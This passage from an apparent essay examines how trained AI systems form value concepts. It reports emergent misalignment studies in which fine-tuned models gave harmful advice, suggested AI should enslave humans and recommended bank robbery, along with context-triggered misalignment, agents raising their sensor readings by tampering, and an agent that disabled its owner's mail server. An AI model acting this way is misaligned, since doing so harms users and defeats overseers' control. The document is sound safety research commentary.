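Guarini thinks they also need standards, though these may have exceptions. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he requires a standard to be "surveyable", meaning limited in length and complexity. "Killing counts against an act, except in these few circumstances" would qualify if the list were short enough to use in reasoning. The pattern that Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue for might be far too long. In that case moral judgement would follow a pattern, but people could use only rough summaries of it when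 they argued or changed their minds.

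## Abstraction in the values of trained AI systems

Guarini's network judged short cases in which a person had already named every relevant feature. Large language models must find such features themselves in ordinary text. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from experiments in which researchers taught a model one bad habit and the model began to behave badly in general.

### Training on insecure code

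In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each example, the answer to a user's request was code with a security hole, given without warning. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the published paper, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. On a set of questions unrelated to programming, it also gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

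The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected. The rate was 6 per cent on a set of 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two comparisons by Betley and colleagues. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The code in the teaching examples was nearly the same as in the examples that led to misalignment, so the code alone can't explain the change. The main difference was whether the user wanted the flaw.

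Nadaf describes one explanation, the inference account, on which the examples serve as evidence about what kind of author wrote them. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the author is malicious rather than careful. If a malicious author hides a flaw in 80 per cent of programs and a careful one leaves a flaw in 1 per cent, each flawed program multiplies the odds by 80. After three of them, the odds are

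$$\frac{1}{999} \times 80^3 \approx 512$$

to 1 that the author is malicious. Such an author would probably give bad advice about medicine and money too, so the lesson spreads to other subjects. But if the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, a careful author would supply it as readily as a malicious one, and the odds stay the same.

### Turning a persona up and down

Training doesn't calculate such odds explicitly, but it could have a similar effect by strengthening an internal state that the model already has. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a state in GPT-4o. They first showed that wrong answers in subjects other than code can also cause misalignment. Fine-tuning the model on wrong answers about any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning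 on correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank to somebody who needed money quickly.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity down into separate features, each a pattern of activity across many units. Out of 2.1 million features, they chose 1,000 that had become more active after the fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened each one to see how the answers changed. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the bad behaviour in the fine-tuned models.

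This feature is an invariant representation because it became more active whether the bad training examples were about code, health or cars. Changing it also changed the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate many kinds of speaker from its original training text. When fine-tuning rewards bad answers on one subject, the model can improve by more strongly imitating a speaker who gives bad answers, and that speaker also behaves badly on other subjects.

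In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested whether the state exists before fine-tuning. He had an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, process the same answer twice, first after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and then after one that described the speaker as careful. The words of the answer were identical, so the difference in the model's activity came from the description of the speaker. The differences for four unrelated subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random patterns would.

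He then blocked these shared patterns while fine-tuning the model on bad examples, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Blocking the same number of random patterns made no difference. When he added the shared patterns to a model that had not been trained on bad examples, up to 45.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. However, blocking the patterns also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training examples, so it may have disrupted the original learning as well as the generalisation from it.

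It is less clear that these states represent right and wrong, because a model might have learned what villains in stories are like without having a general concept of wrongness. But even to imitate a villain, it has to group together insecure code, dangerous medical advice and bank robbery, which have little in common except that they harm people or break rules, so the grouping is at least partly evaluative. To show that it is also a recombinable concept, researchers would have to find that the same state affects how the model judges other people's actions, not just how it chooses its own words.

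There also seems to be more than one such state. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce the errors. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds they showed.

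### What else could explain the effect

One rival explanation is that fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the models that were best aligned at the start tended to lose the most alignment, which fits this explanation. The paper's title attributes the effect to too much training, though the paper did reproduce it in GPT-4o, where deception increased the most. But Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had little safety training to lose, because it had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

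*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared the two explanations directly. In the misaligned models it studied, fine-tuning had moved internal activity towards a "misalignment persona" rather than back towards its state before the models learned to follow instructions. The comparison is partly circular, because the persona pattern came from some of the same misaligned models.

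Superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect turned out to come from differences in answer length. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) warns that a pattern calculated by comparing good answers with bad ones may reflect their content or style. Nadaf's method avoids differences in content by using identical answers, and he found that about 82 per cent of the persona patterns lay outside those for style.

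His other results are less favourable to the inference account. When he fine-tuned his model on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent when the same code was framed as teaching material. The first step of training did push the model slightly more towards misaligned answers without the teaching framing, but that difference didn't show up in its eventual answers. The comparison that best supports an evaluative reading may therefore not hold for smaller models.

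The scoring adds some uncertainty. A second model usually rates each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and researchers count a coherent answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. Nadaf's rating model gave only about ten different scores, so the measured rate of misalignment depended largely on how often it gave one particular score.

The effect of a persona can also depend on context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. Even when much of the mixture was insecure code, the models seemed aligned on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers when the prompt made the conversation look like a coding task. A general evaluative state may therefore exist without affecting every answer, and a test with only ordinary questions could miss it.

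The experiments that strengthen or block internal states make it very likely that these models have some broad state linking bad behaviour on different subjects. It is less clear what that state represents, and Domingues and colleagues point out that the competing explanations are hard to compare because researchers have tested them on such different models and data.

### Moral advice that depends on the wording

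In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared the answers of several language models and 285 Americans to 22 dilemmas. The models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. In a second study, with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so these models could approve of an action under one phrasing of the question and oppose it under another. People did not show this bias. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more realistic dilemmas.

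Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' answers. They concluded that earlier claims about the moral views of language models could not be upheld.

Those studies tested models that are now old. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten more recent ones on 20 dilemmas and found a way to separate a model's view from its answering habits. Each model answered two versions of a question, such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Let $p_+$ be the probability that it supports the action when "yes" means support, and $p_-$ the probability when "no" means support. Then

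$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1 \qquad\qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here $z$ estimates the model's view of the action, from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour), and $b$ measures its tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question. A model that answers "no" to each question 90 per cent of the time has $p_+ = 0.1$ and $p_- = 0.9$. Its $z$ is 0 and its $b$ is −0.8, so it shows no view of the action but a strong preference for "no". A model that answers "yes" to the first question 90 per cent of the time and "no" to the second equally often has a $z$ of 0.8 and a $b$ of 0.

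Every model had some bias of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a total bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and the rest from a preference for the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, seemed almost unbiased on ordinary yes-no questions without extended reasoning. But when the answers were labelled A and B, it favoured whichever letter meant "yes", by 0.42. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases with extended reasoning, but several clear ones without it.

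Huang also asked the models to rate how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 combinations of scale and wording. These ratings were much more consistent than the yes-no answers. They typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on the scale from −1 to 1, while the biases in the yes-no answers reached 0.9. When the models explained their decisions in their own words, the decisions mostly agreed with the ratings.

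The models therefore seem to have fairly stable views of these dilemmas, and the yes-no format distorts how they express them. Cheung and colleagues' results show that a model's moral answers can be unreliable, but they are weaker evidence that the model has no general view. Huang's results don't show that the models' views are correct. They also don't show that a single internal state produces the consistent ratings, since a model could have learned several separate ways of giving similar ratings to differently worded questions. To find out, researchers would need to swap internal activity between prompts, as they did with role variables.

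### Specific rules and general principles

Developers can give a model values through examples of good behaviour, specific rules or general principles. If it is given only examples, the model has to work out what they have in common. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic developed, people write a set of principles called a constitution. A model then uses it to criticise and revise answers, and to choose between pairs of answers. The revisions and choices become training data, so people don't have to judge each answer.

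*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines how detailed a constitution needs to be. Researchers at Anthropic trained models with a single principle, which amounted to doing what is best for humanity. The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in gaining power, although the principle did not mention power. More detailed constitutions still gave better control over particular kinds of harm. These models are now old, but the result suggests that a large model can work out much from one very general instruction.

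Suppose a developer doesn't want a model to help burglars. A rule against explaining how to pick locks is easy to check, but it doesn't cover a question about hacking the app that opens a smart lock. It may also stop the model from helping someone who is locked out of their own shed. A principle against helping people harm others covers the smart lock and permits help with the shed. But it leaves the model to decide what counts as harm, and the model might refuse to criticize a poem honestly because that could hurt the poet's feelings.

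*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes how general principles can introduce bias. A model draws the meaning of a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training text, which may represent some points of view much better than others. Developers may not notice the resulting bias until people are already using the model.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and relies on the model's judgement, but it also includes a short list of absolute rules, such as never helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic worries that a narrow rule could teach a model more than intended. A model that learns always to recommend professional help when people discuss their feelings, even when this is not in their interest, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping them.

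Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiments make this concern more plausible, because there too a narrow lesson apparently taught the model something about what kind of speaker it was. They also suggest why reasons might help. Training on insecure code no longer made the model broadly misaligned when the request gave a good reason for writing it. But that reason came from the user and made a harmful-looking act innocent, so the result doesn't show that a model given reasons for good behaviour will apply them well in new cases.

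### Whether other minds would form our concepts

A principle against harm works as intended only if the model's concept of harm is close to that of the people who wrote it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect such agreement. Under this hypothesis, most details of a system have little effect on anything far away, so a short summary is enough to predict the system's effects there. For example, a litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but someone across the room needs only a few facts, such as its pressure, to predict whether it will burst its container. Many different kinds of learner should therefore arrive at roughly the same summaries.

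Millidge's definition makes the quality of a summary depend on the questions people want to answer. If Wentworth is right, the same few summaries are enough to answer most questions about distant effects, so agents with different purposes will still share many concepts.

Critics reply that such agreement depends on the learners being alike. A robot without a sense of smell has little reason to distinguish fresh from rancid butter. A robot with plenty of memory may not need to group cases that one with less memory would have to group. Goals matter too, even for robots that work in the same orchard with the same cameras. A robot that picks apples has to distinguish ripe from unripe fruit, while one that prunes the trees has to distinguish living from dead branches.

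Defenders of the hypothesis accept that not every mind will use every natural abstraction. They claim that there are relatively few good ones, and that minds that need one will find the same one, because the alternatives take far more data or calculation. An agent may also need a concept in order to predict other agents that use it. If the picking robot has to predict which branches the pruning robot will cut, it needs the concept of a dead branch too. The more capable an agent is, the more of these concepts it should need.

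This reply saves the hypothesis but makes it less useful for predicting which concepts a particular AI will have. It is also more convincing for trees than for justice, because the concept of a tree depends mostly on what trees are like, while the concept of justice probably depends partly on human feelings and history. An AI could still learn the concept of justice by studying people, but it might use the concept only to predict what they will do, without being guided by it.

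Language models seem to group bad acts roughly as people do. This similarity is weak evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the models learned from human writing, and Vetter and colleagues linked some of the relevant features to human stories about villains. It shows that a model can learn human categories from human text, but not that it would learn them from observing the world alone.

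### Learning "harm" from injuries

Suppose developers train an agent to avoid harm, using only cases in which somebody is physically injured. At least three concepts fit every case, so the agent might learn to avoid damaging bodies, causing physical pain, or making people worse off.

| Act | Damages the body | Causes physical pain | Leaves the person worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking someone's arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
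| Giving someone a painless poison | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resetting a dislocated shoulder | No | Yes | No |
| Emptying someone's savings account | No | No | Yes |

If every training case is like the broken arm, an agent with any of these concepts will get every case right. It will also do well on new cases of the same kind, as Li and Webb's networks did when every word always had the same role. The agents would differ on the other three cases. One that had learned to avoid bodily damage would treat emptying the savings account as acceptable, and one that had learned to avoid pain would leave the shoulder dislocated.

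Training on the other three cases would separate these three concepts. But the agent could still learn a concept that doesn't count a breach of privacy as harm if the victim never finds out, and the developers may not think to include such a case. Using the word "harm" can help with a language model, because it has already been trained on text about theft and betrayal as well as broken bones. Its answers to new cases then depend on how people use the word, and people disagree about many of those cases.

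### Goals stated in concepts that the agent replaces

Even if an agent learns the right concept, it may later replace the description of the world on which that concept depends. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that uses classical physics and whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects. Its new description of the world may not mention atoms at all, so it no longer has a clear way to tell whether it is achieving its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world.

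One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which do not change when the agent revises its theory. De Blanc rejects this because people want the agent to change the world, and it could instead raise its readings by interfering with the sensors.

He suggests translating the goal instead. Let $U$ be the function that says how good each state in the old description is. The agent looks for a mapping $\phi$ from the new states to the old ones and judges each new state by the old states it corresponds to:

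$$U_{\text{new}} = U \circ \phi$$

A good mapping between the old and new descriptions preserves what the agent sees and how its actions lead from one state to another. Suppose the agent translates a new state into the old description, predicts what moving left will do, and translates the result back. It should get about the same answer as if it had made the prediction in the new description.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. His program matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. The program matched the new middle position about equally to the old second and third positions.

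That goal is easy to translate because the ends are easy to recognise. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same mapping would give the new second position a value of 1 and the new middle position a value of about 0.5. The agent would then treat the middle as about half as good as the second position, although its original goal doesn't determine whether it should.

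De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It handles only worlds with a finite number of states, requires too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. It also preserves mistakes in the agent's original concepts. If an agent learned that harm means bodily damage and later started to describe people as collections of cells, a perfect translation would give it an equivalent concept in terms of cells, and emptying somebody's savings account would still not count as harm.

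People face such changes too, as when machines that kept hearts beating made doctors reconsider what death was. The doctors asked why death had mattered, rather than simply translating the old definition. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values so that we can build agents that do the same.

### Overlooked details and judgements that are hard to check

Particularists, who favour judging case by case, object that an agent guided by general principles will overlook details that matter morally. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to protect a secret for someone other than its owner. It could have asked that person to change their password. Instead it disabled its own mail server, without considering that its owner would also lose the use of it. The example shows what can go wrong when an agent pursues one value and ignores everything else, though it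 is not a clear case of a bad principle, because the agent may have failed to predict the consequences.

A defender of principles can reply that an agent may leave out a detail at first and bring it back later. The planning program ABSTRIPS ignored doors while it chose a route but checked them before the robot moved. An agent could similarly choose a plan by general principles, then check whom each step would affect and ask its owner before doing anything that is hard to undo. This helps only if the agent represents the details and can recognise which ones matter.

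Supporters of written principles object that an agent is hard to audit and predict if it judges each case separately. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) explains that one advantage of a constitution is that people can read the principles a system is supposed to follow. But reading them doesn't show whether the system follows them. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how well models trained on a constitution follow its individual principles.

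Auditors can also test a case-by-case agent without a list of its principles. They could give it pairs of cases that differ in a single detail, such as the order of the options or the name of the person involved, and check whether its verdict changes only when it should. If the agent compares new cases with stored ones, it could show which past cases led to its decision, as a judge cites precedents. This would make a single decision easier to examine, but it would be less useful for predicting how the agent will decide a case unlike any it has stored.

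Auditors may be able to predict more by examining a model's internal activity. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona became clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, before their behavioural tests detected any misalignment. Auditors can get this warning because the model uses one general state across many subjects, whereas an agent that had learned a separate response to every case would have no such state to monitor.
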